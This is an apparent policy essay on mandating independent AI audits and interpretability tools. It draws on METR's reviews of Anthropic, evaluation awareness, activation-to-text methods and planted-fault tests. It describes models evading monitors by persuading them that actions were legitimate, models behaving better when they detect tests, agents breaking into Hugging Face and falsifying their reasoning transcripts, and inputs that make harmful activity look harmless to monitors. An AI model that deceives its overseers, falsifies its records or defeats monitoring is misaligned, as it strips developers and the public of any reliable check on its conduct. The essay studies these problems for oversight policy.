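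### The audited company controls the access

An auditor that sees only a finished model can't check how the developer trained it or whether internal monitoring works. In October 2026 Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. The team has six members, who received company hardware and a place to work. Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers:

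| Tier | What the evaluator sees | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only what Anthropic thinks a narrow study needs | Anthropic has to approve it |
| 2 | More than in tier 1 | The evaluator, but Anthropic can remove agreed types of information |
| 3 (METR) | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk team sees | The same as tier 2 |

Even at tier 3, METR generally cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or details of how Anthropic's models are built. Anthropic also has the final say on whether information is of a type it can remove. METR can tell the public how much access it had, which gives readers some protection against a misleading report.

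Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside the largest banks. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that a bank can't opt out of its examiner, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. The objection is sound, and a mandate could address it by giving auditors a legal right to the records they need. Illinois's law does this only partly, because it lets developers restrict note-taking and keep documents on their own premises.

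Developers have reason to be cautious about giving auditors access, because an auditor holding several companies' secrets would attract thieves. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents that year. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense, and in May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called the incidents near misses and increased its spending on security. A law that required deep access would make security a larger part of every auditor's costs, which would favour big firms.

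### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's work on Anthropic in 2026 shows what a capable outsider can learn and how much depends on the company. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend, was low as of 15 July. Anthropic reached this conclusion because it thought that its models were unlikely to be good at acting covertly, that the faults it knew about would cause little harm, and that a severe hidden fault affecting all of a model's behaviour was very unlikely. It also thought its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from most of the remaining faults.

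Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and could not inspect its systems, because Anthropic had engaged them before it announced the new access. They called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have blocked the review or removed any part of it, but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions after Anthropic's comments.

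They agreed the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They also doubted that the report's methods would have reliably detected a higher risk.

One weakness was the test of covert ability that Anthropic used to judge whether a model could evade its internal monitoring. The test left out some methods, such as persuading the monitor that a harmful action was legitimate, which models later did in real incidents. Some of those incidents also involved hidden faults that appeared only in certain situations, which cast doubt on Anthropic's argument that such faults would be rare.

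The internal report also included examples, missing from the public version, of worrying things models had done and how the monitoring had responded. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, and that two ways a model might sabotage safety research were more likely. They recommended publishing four of the withheld items and having testers attack the whole monitoring system to find gaps.

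This was useful work for a review based on one document. An ordinary compliance audit might have confirmed Anthropic's conclusion and missed the weakness in the argument for it. Earlier reviews had found similar problems. In March METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was very low, but found several of the supporting claims weak. In May METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that the same model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", and METR accepted the conclusion only because of evidence from elsewhere.

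METR had much better access for its next reviews. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR learned more than it had in October, but readers could check less of its reasoning. A government body with a right to the full report could check that reasoning for them.

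### Too few people to do the work

A thorough review takes a lot of skilled labour. When SecureBio, a research organisation that works on biological threats, reviewed just the chemical and biological section of an earlier Anthropic report, it received 110 pages of extra material. Anthropic answered more than 70 further questions over two months.

METR has only about 35 employees, according to Gyges, and not all of them evaluate models. Developers also want to hire the people who can do this work, though some people leave developers to join evaluators. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, announced that he would join METR two weeks after leaving Anthropic. Brundage and colleagues want a waiting period for anyone moving between a developer and an auditor, in either direction. This would reduce conflicts of interest but make auditors harder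 to find, at least at first.

A mandate would raise auditors' pay and attract more people to the field, but training them would take time. When the United States first required controlled drug trials, few researchers knew how to run them. If a law takes effect before enough auditors are trained, developers may hire general consultants who can check documents but can't tell whether a test of a model is any good.

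The British government prefers to build the AI assurance profession before requiring anyone to use it. Its roadmap says that independent firms make up a fairly small part of the country's AI assurance market. The government lists the main obstacles as uncertain quality, a shortage of skills, poor access to information and too little research on new methods. Its first steps include a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, neither of which requires developers to buy assurance services or open their records.

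A mandate can require more checks than inspectors can carry out, as happened with medical devices in the EU. In 2017 the EU tightened its rules for these devices, many of which need a check by an approved certification body before they can be sold. By October 2022 these bodies had received about 8,100 applications under the new rules but had issued only about 2,000 certificates, according to the European Commission. In 2023 the EU postponed the deadlines to 2027 and 2028, partly to avoid shortages of devices. The same bodies will check many medical devices that contain AI. Most other high-risk AI systems need no outside check, which limits the strain on certification bodies but also the demand for new ones.

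### Tests that date, and models that notice them

A crash test can stay useful for decades, but a test of an AI model may become too easy within months. In June 2026, METR ran 38 of its hardest software tasks on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do (METR 2026). METR said it would need additional hard tasks to find that limit through testing alone.

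Less than three months later, METR (2026) assessed the next version, Mythos 5.1, mainly from information that Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also ran a few tests over ten business days. It was not paid, and Anthropic could review and edit the text. When an evaluator's own tests can't measure a model's limits, it has to rely more on the company it is evaluating.

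Short-lived tests are also expensive. Suppose a test costs $2 million to develop and four developers buy it, so each must pay $500,000 to cover the cost. If the test is useful for three years, each developer pays about $170,000 per year of use. If it is useful for six months, the rate is $1 million a year, six times as high. A mandate could support this spending by guaranteeing customers for each new test. But if it names a particular test, suppliers can keep selling that test after it stops being informative.

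A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and Anthropic's August report acknowledges as a limitation that it may be more common than the company believes. Volkswagen's cars did something similar, but engineers had written the software that detected the test. During training, a model could learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, so even an honest developer might report a falsely good result.

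Auditors could make tests more realistic, run them without warning and compare the results with records of how the model behaves in ordinary use. The developer holds those records, so here a legal right of access would directly improve the science. But a law can't ensure that the comparison works, because a model that behaves well until it gets a rare opportunity to misbehave would look safe in both the tests and the records.

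### No agreed pass mark

Converter makers in the 1970s knew how many grams of each pollutant a car could emit, but AI auditors have no such limit for the risk of a catastrophe. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that auditing depends on meaningful standards and strong reasons to meet them. Without these, an auditor can do little more than judge whether a developer has kept its own promises.

A threshold can be hard to apply even when the developer chose it. METR thought Anthropic's models might have crossed the early warning threshold for automated research, but much of the evidence could plausibly be interpreted in more than one way, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to weigh it. If the law had required a pass-or-fail verdict, the auditor would have had to hide that uncertainty or fail a company that might have complied.

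Legislators could begin with narrower requirements that auditors know how to measure, such as a standard for the monitoring that Jurkovic and colleagues wanted testers to attack. If testers planted 300 harmful actions and the monitor caught every one, they could be about 95% confident that it misses no more than 1% of such actions. A rule could set a maximum miss rate and let developers choose how to meet it, which would give suppliers a reason to build better monitors. The result would cover only the kinds of attack testers had thought of, so they would have to keep inventing new ones.

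### Who should be allowed to audit?

Established audit firms such as Desai's want rules on who can enter the market, which would also hurt their cheaper competitors. Evaluators such as METR have a different interest because rules copied from accounting might exclude them.

Gyges argues that METR would fail the independence test that accountants face. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges estimates that METR's free use of developers' models is worth millions of dollars, and adds that $10 million of METR's recent funding came through a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Coefficient Giving, whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, paid for that programme. None of this shows that METR softened a finding, and its reviews have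 been quite critical, but the public would have less reason to trust a favourable report.

Commercial auditors have more direct conflicts of interest. Anthropic says an evaluator should not hold shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially, but it is paying Accenture directly for its evaluations. Accenture could survive losing Anthropic as a client, but the team doing the evaluations might not. Anthropic would prefer the money to come from a government or a fund with several contributors, but says neither source of funding exists yet.

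A mandate could create such a fund by charging every covered developer a fee. The fund could then assign auditors and pay for random rechecks. It would matter less who could enter the market, because the rechecks would catch at least some bad audits. Accreditation would still help exclude unskilled auditors, but it offers weak protection on its own, as Gujarat's certified auditors showed.

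## Would a mandate advance interpretability?

An auditor could trust a good test result more after checking that the model had not realised it was being tested. Interpretability tools can already do some of this checking by reading a model's internal activity instead of its answers. Frontier developers build most of these tools themselves, without being legally required to. A mandate would advance interpretability only if it led to better tools, or wider use, than developers would choose anyway.

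### Turning activations into text

A language model processes words as long lists of numbers, called activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to translate them into English. Researchers start with three copies of a model. They leave the first alone and take activations from it. They train the second to turn each activation into a short text, and the third to turn that text back into an activation:

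activation → text → reconstructed activation.

Both copies score better when the reconstruction is closer to the original, so the text has to contain information about the original. For example, when a Claude model was writing a rhyming couplet, the text showed that the model was planning to end on "rabbit" before it wrote the word.

However, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that nothing in the training directly rewards text for being true or even readable. They found that the text became more informative during training anyway, but it still contains errors, such as a quotation about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the input. Researchers can catch an invented quotation more easily than a false claim about the model's reasoning, so they look for recurring themes and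 check them with other methods.

Anthropic used the method in its safety assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In one test, a model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down, and also learns something it could use to blackmail him. Sometimes the model behaved well and wrote nothing about being tested, but the translated activations described a "constructed scenario". In a test of whether a model would do damage while coding, signs that it suspected a test appeared 16% of the time, although it never mentioned one. They appeared in under 1% of the real conversations that Anthropic checked. This difference is reassuring, because a faulty translator might have reported suspicion in the real conversations too.

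Anthropic also gave a model a hidden motive and asked an automated auditor to find it. With the new method, the auditor succeeded in 12–15% of attempts without seeing the training data used to plant the motive, compared with under 3% using other tools. This is a large improvement, but the auditor still failed in most attempts.

### How far the science has come

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain a model's mechanisms completely, by splitting the network into parts that people can understand. In December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had moved towards work likely to help safety within 18 months. A complete account has proved difficult. Translating internal activity into text is easier, and Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on tools that do this, but the team does not think they are reliable enough to be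 a primary defence.

Better tools are becoming more urgent because newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems.

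Cammarata is much more hopeful about the original aim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Researchers once found a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many concluded from such cases that networks pack unrelated ideas together when they run short of neurons, but Cammarata blames that model's design and weak tools. In models with ordinary design improvements, he found that 99–100% of neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. He calls this a working hypothesis, and he works for Goodfire, a start-up that sells interpretability. Understanding most neurons individually may also not be enough to predict what a whole model will do.

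Investigators still work without interpretability tools in serious cases. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI. They relied mostly on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning. The agents had researched how to falsify those transcripts, and METR found small falsified passages in about 7% of the ones it evaluated. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) points out that METR's 91-page report never mentions interpretability. The model's activations might have provided a second source of evidence, but METR could not run the main model involved. Even with access, the tools might not have helped much. Google DeepMind's team, quoted by Henry, says that most of them struggle with long agent tasks.

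### Laws that already require explanations

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has entitled rejected credit applicants in the United States to a statement of the specific reasons. Official guidance suggests that lenders compare the applicant's points on each factor with other applicants' averages, and says more than four reasons are unlikely to help. The lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

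This worked well for traditional scorecards, which add up points. In a machine-learning model, the effect of one factor can depend on all the others. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in 2022 that lenders must give specific reasons even if their models are complex. Lenders could keep their models simple or buy a tool that estimates how much each factor mattered.

SHAP, a widely used method of this kind, averages a factor's effect on the score over every order in which the factors could be included. Suppose an average applicant scores 600 and a rejected one scores 540. Her score would be 560 based only on her debt and 590 based only on her income. Including her debt lowers the score by 40 points if it comes first and by 50 if it comes second, so debt gets a contribution of −45. Income gets −15 by the same calculation. The two contributions add up to the 60-point gap, and the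 lender lists debt as the main reason.

The tool estimates what the model would do without knowing the debt by substituting other values and running the model again. Some of the resulting applicants could not exist. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) used these artificial cases to hide discrimination from SHAP and a similar tool, LIME. Their model based its decisions on race for real people, but used a harmless factor when it detected an artificial case. The tools then often ranked the harmless factor as the most important. Volkswagen's software had defeated the emissions test in much the same way.

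That experiment shows that a dishonest lender could cheat, but it doesn't show that ordinary explanations are usually wrong. In 2022, the research organisation FinRegLab and Stanford researchers tested commercial and open-source explanation tools on lending models. Some tools reliably identified the factors behind rejections, but quality varied and no tool was best at everything.

European law is broader. The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In February 2025 the EU's highest court applied this right to the case of an Austrian woman whom a mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court said that giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but that telling her how different personal data would have changed the result might be. That wording favours "counterfactual"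 explanations, such as "with €200 less debt, you would have passed". A company can produce one by trying different inputs, without knowing how the model works inside.

The American and European rules have therefore mainly created demand for cheap, after-the-fact explanations of individual decisions. University researchers developed SHAP and LIME for machine learning in general, so the rules probably did more to spread such tools than to prompt their invention. Customers also can't tell whether a plausible reason is the true one, which favors a compliance market.

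### Three rules for looking inside a model

Legislators could require developers to use a particular tool, to report what their tools show, or to find hidden faults at a stated rate.

| Rule | What the developer would buy | How it could game the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Design standard | The named tool and computing time | Run the tool on a few easy cases |
| Process requirement | Analysts and report writers | Look less closely or use a vague scale |
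| Performance standard | The cheapest method that finds the faults | Tune the method to the expected faults |

The main problem with a design standard is that the tools change fast. In 2026, Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model is representing partway through its work. By October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) had published a version in *Circuits Updates* that more reliably found the steps in a model's reasoning. A law requiring the first version would have guaranteed sales of an inferior tool. If Cammarata is right, a law requiring any of today's translation tools might also pull researchers away from a better approach.

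A developer that must show clean readings from an interpretability tool could also train its model until the tool finds nothing. That training might teach the model to hide a fault instead of removing it. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) searched for inputs that made harmful activity look harmless to monitors. In some tests, detection fell from 100% to zero while the model still carried out 90% of the harmful requests. Henry suggests that a model that behaves well only when watched would not obviously defeat a tool that reads its computations. Bailey and colleagues' result makes that less reassuring, at least when somebody is optimising against the tool.

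A reporting rule would leave developers free to switch to better tools. Anthropic already publishes some findings voluntarily. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's report that in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 32% for Claude Opus 5, readings of the model's internals linked its awareness of being tested to a choice it made. cheema complains that the wording leaves it unclear how common this awareness is, and that Anthropic says little about how much it changes the model's behaviour. A law could require developers to report both.

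However, a developer with poor tools would find fewer cases and look safer. If a competitor reported 5%, readers could not tell whether its model was less aware of tests or its analysts had missed most cases. A reporting rule would need at least a common scale and a minimum number of transcripts. Even then, a company that invested in a more sensitive tool would publish worse results than before, which would discourage the investment.

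### Finding planted faults

A performance standard would avoid that problem by rewarding detection. A testing body could train hidden faults into some copies of a model, and the developer or its auditor would have to identify the faulty ones. IARPA, a research agency for American intelligence services, ran a similar programme called TrojAI, in which researchers competed to detect networks with planted triggers. Their detectors had to work on networks the researchers had not seen.

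The rule would have to limit false alarms as well as missed faults, because a tool that flags every model catches all the faulty ones. Suppose each attempt to find a planted fault has a 15% chance of success, about the best rate in Anthropic's experiment. If attempts were independent, ten of them would find the fault at least once about 80% of the time:

1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.80.

But if each attempt also had a 5% chance of reporting a fault in a sound model, ten attempts would wrongly flag about 40% of sound models. Many of the same errors would probably recur across attempts, so the real gain would be smaller.

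False alarms matter even more for monitors that run all day. Suppose a developer's agents take a million actions a day, ten of which are harmful, a monitor catches eight of the harmful ones, and a person takes five minutes to check each alarm.

| False alarm rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real | Hours of checking a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 0.02% | 4,167 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.8% | 84 |
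| 0.01% | 100 | 7% | 9 |

A monitor with a 5% false alarm rate would need over 500 people working eight-hour days to review its alarms, and they would probably start dismissing alarms without looking. At a rate of 0.01%, one or two people could handle the work. A rule that required 80% detection and allowed 5% false alarms would therefore sound strict but produce a useless monitor. If the rule allowed only 0.01%, suppliers would have a good reason to make their tools more precise.

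The testing body would also need many faulty copies. If it planted faults in only ten copies and required a supplier to find at least eight, a tool that finds 60% on average would pass by luck about 17% of the time. With 100 faulty copies and a pass mark of 80, the same tool would almost never pass.

But planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Anthropic calls its experiment a toy model of misalignment because researchers deliberately trained one motive into the AI, which caused dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. A real fault might appear only once in a million tasks. The testing body would have to keep inventing new kinds of fault and keep them secret, for the same reason that regulators made car emissions tests less predictable.

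A performance standard might not advance interpretability. If a developer could find the planted faults by searching the training data or reading the model's written reasoning, it would not need to look inside the model. Carmakers similarly met California's first exhaust limits by adjusting engines instead of buying converters. Searching data or reading the model's reasoning would be fine for safety if it also caught real faults. Legislators who want to reward interpretability could include planted faults that never appear in the model's writing and let the auditor see activations but not training data.

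### Who could supply the tools?

Most interpretability expertise is inside frontier developers or close to them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) was written by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, independent research groups such as EleutherAI, and universities including Harvard and MIT. A mandate would therefore lead developers to spend more on their own teams before they bought much from outside suppliers.

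Goodfire is the most prominent start-up. In February 2026 it raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion (SiliconANGLE, *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform*, 2026). The amount raised is about 18 times what METR spent in 2025. Its customers have included Rakuten, a Japanese internet company that used Goodfire's methods to detect personal information.

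Security breaches seem to have done more for Goodfire's business with OpenAI than any law has. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders spoke to Goodfire several times while staff were trying to understand that summer's breaches, and that they considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside groups that would work inside OpenAI.

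Goodfire will monitor and debug training runs at OpenAI, mainly for the company's own researchers, and will publish some findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He still welcomes the extra help, and he relays a report that Goodfire turned down the purchase because it thought it could do more good otherwise. Anthropic has also invested in Goodfire. A supplier with close ties to two developers could build excellent tools but would be a poor choice to judge whether either company had passed a test.

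Outsiders need a model's activations for interpretability work, and developers rarely share those of their best models. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, asked four teams to find a motive that other researchers had planted in a model. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data all succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send it questions, failed. The sample is tiny, and the experiment does not separate the value of the internals from that of the training data, but the result fits the difficulty METR had at OpenAI.

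Open models offer a partial way around this. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, describes how Goodfire used Ai2's models and published training data to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and test fixes. A supplier can develop a method this way, but it needs a frontier developer's permission to test whether the method works on that developer's model. A right of access for qualified researchers might therefore help outside suppliers more than a rule requiring developers to use interpretability.

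### Paying for progress without a mandate

Governments could instead fund the research directly. In 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute announced a £15 million fund for AI alignment research, which could include interpretability. Public money is most useful for things that no company can easily sell, such as open collections of models with planted faults. It can also support researchers such as Cammarata, whose approach might take years to produce a tool or might never produce one. Scrubber research brought few results until power companies had to buy scrubbers, but frontier developers already want better interpretability tools, so research funding might work better here.

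Developers also give away a lot. Anthropic has released code for translating activations, along with trained translators for several open models, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey have released theirs. Free release spreads the methods quickly but makes it harder for a start-up to charge for them. Fischer and colleagues' model of imitation predicts less private research when good copies are free, and in that case public funding matters more.

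A prize pays for a result instead of a plan. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, awarded $274,000 for ideas on how to elicit the information a model has learned. It received 197 proposals, so a small prize can attract a lot of attention. But the entries were written ideas, and a working tool for a frontier model would cost far more to develop.

Under a purchase commitment, a government or group of donors promises to buy a product if someone makes one that meets a specification. Donors promised $1.5 billion in this way for vaccines to protect people in poor countries against pneumococcal disease, which causes pneumonia and meningitis. Manufacturers then supplied the vaccines on a large scale. But the first vaccines were already late in development, so the commitment mainly gave companies a reason to build factories. This case is weaker evidence that such promises can produce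 something nobody yet knows how to make.

Suppose an interpretability project costs $20 million and has a one-in-four chance of producing a tool that meets the specification. Four grants would cost $80 million and produce one success on average, with a 32% chance of none. Under a purchase commitment, a supplier would invest only if it expected to earn more than $80 million, after production costs, from a tool that worked. The government would pay nothing for a failure, but it would probably have to offer more than $80 million to compensate the supplier for the risk. If the supplier thought the government had only a 50% chance of keeping its promise, that minimum would double to $160 million. University groups usually could not spend $20 million up front, so the commitment would favour well-funded start-ups and the developers themselves.

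A purchase commitment also needs a specification, and nobody has agreed on one for interpretability. The specification could use the same detection and false alarm rates as a performance standard, so it would need the same planted-fault tests. Governments could start by paying for those tests, which would show whether any existing tool is good enough to buy or require. The tests would cost much less than $80 million if the testing body began with open models.
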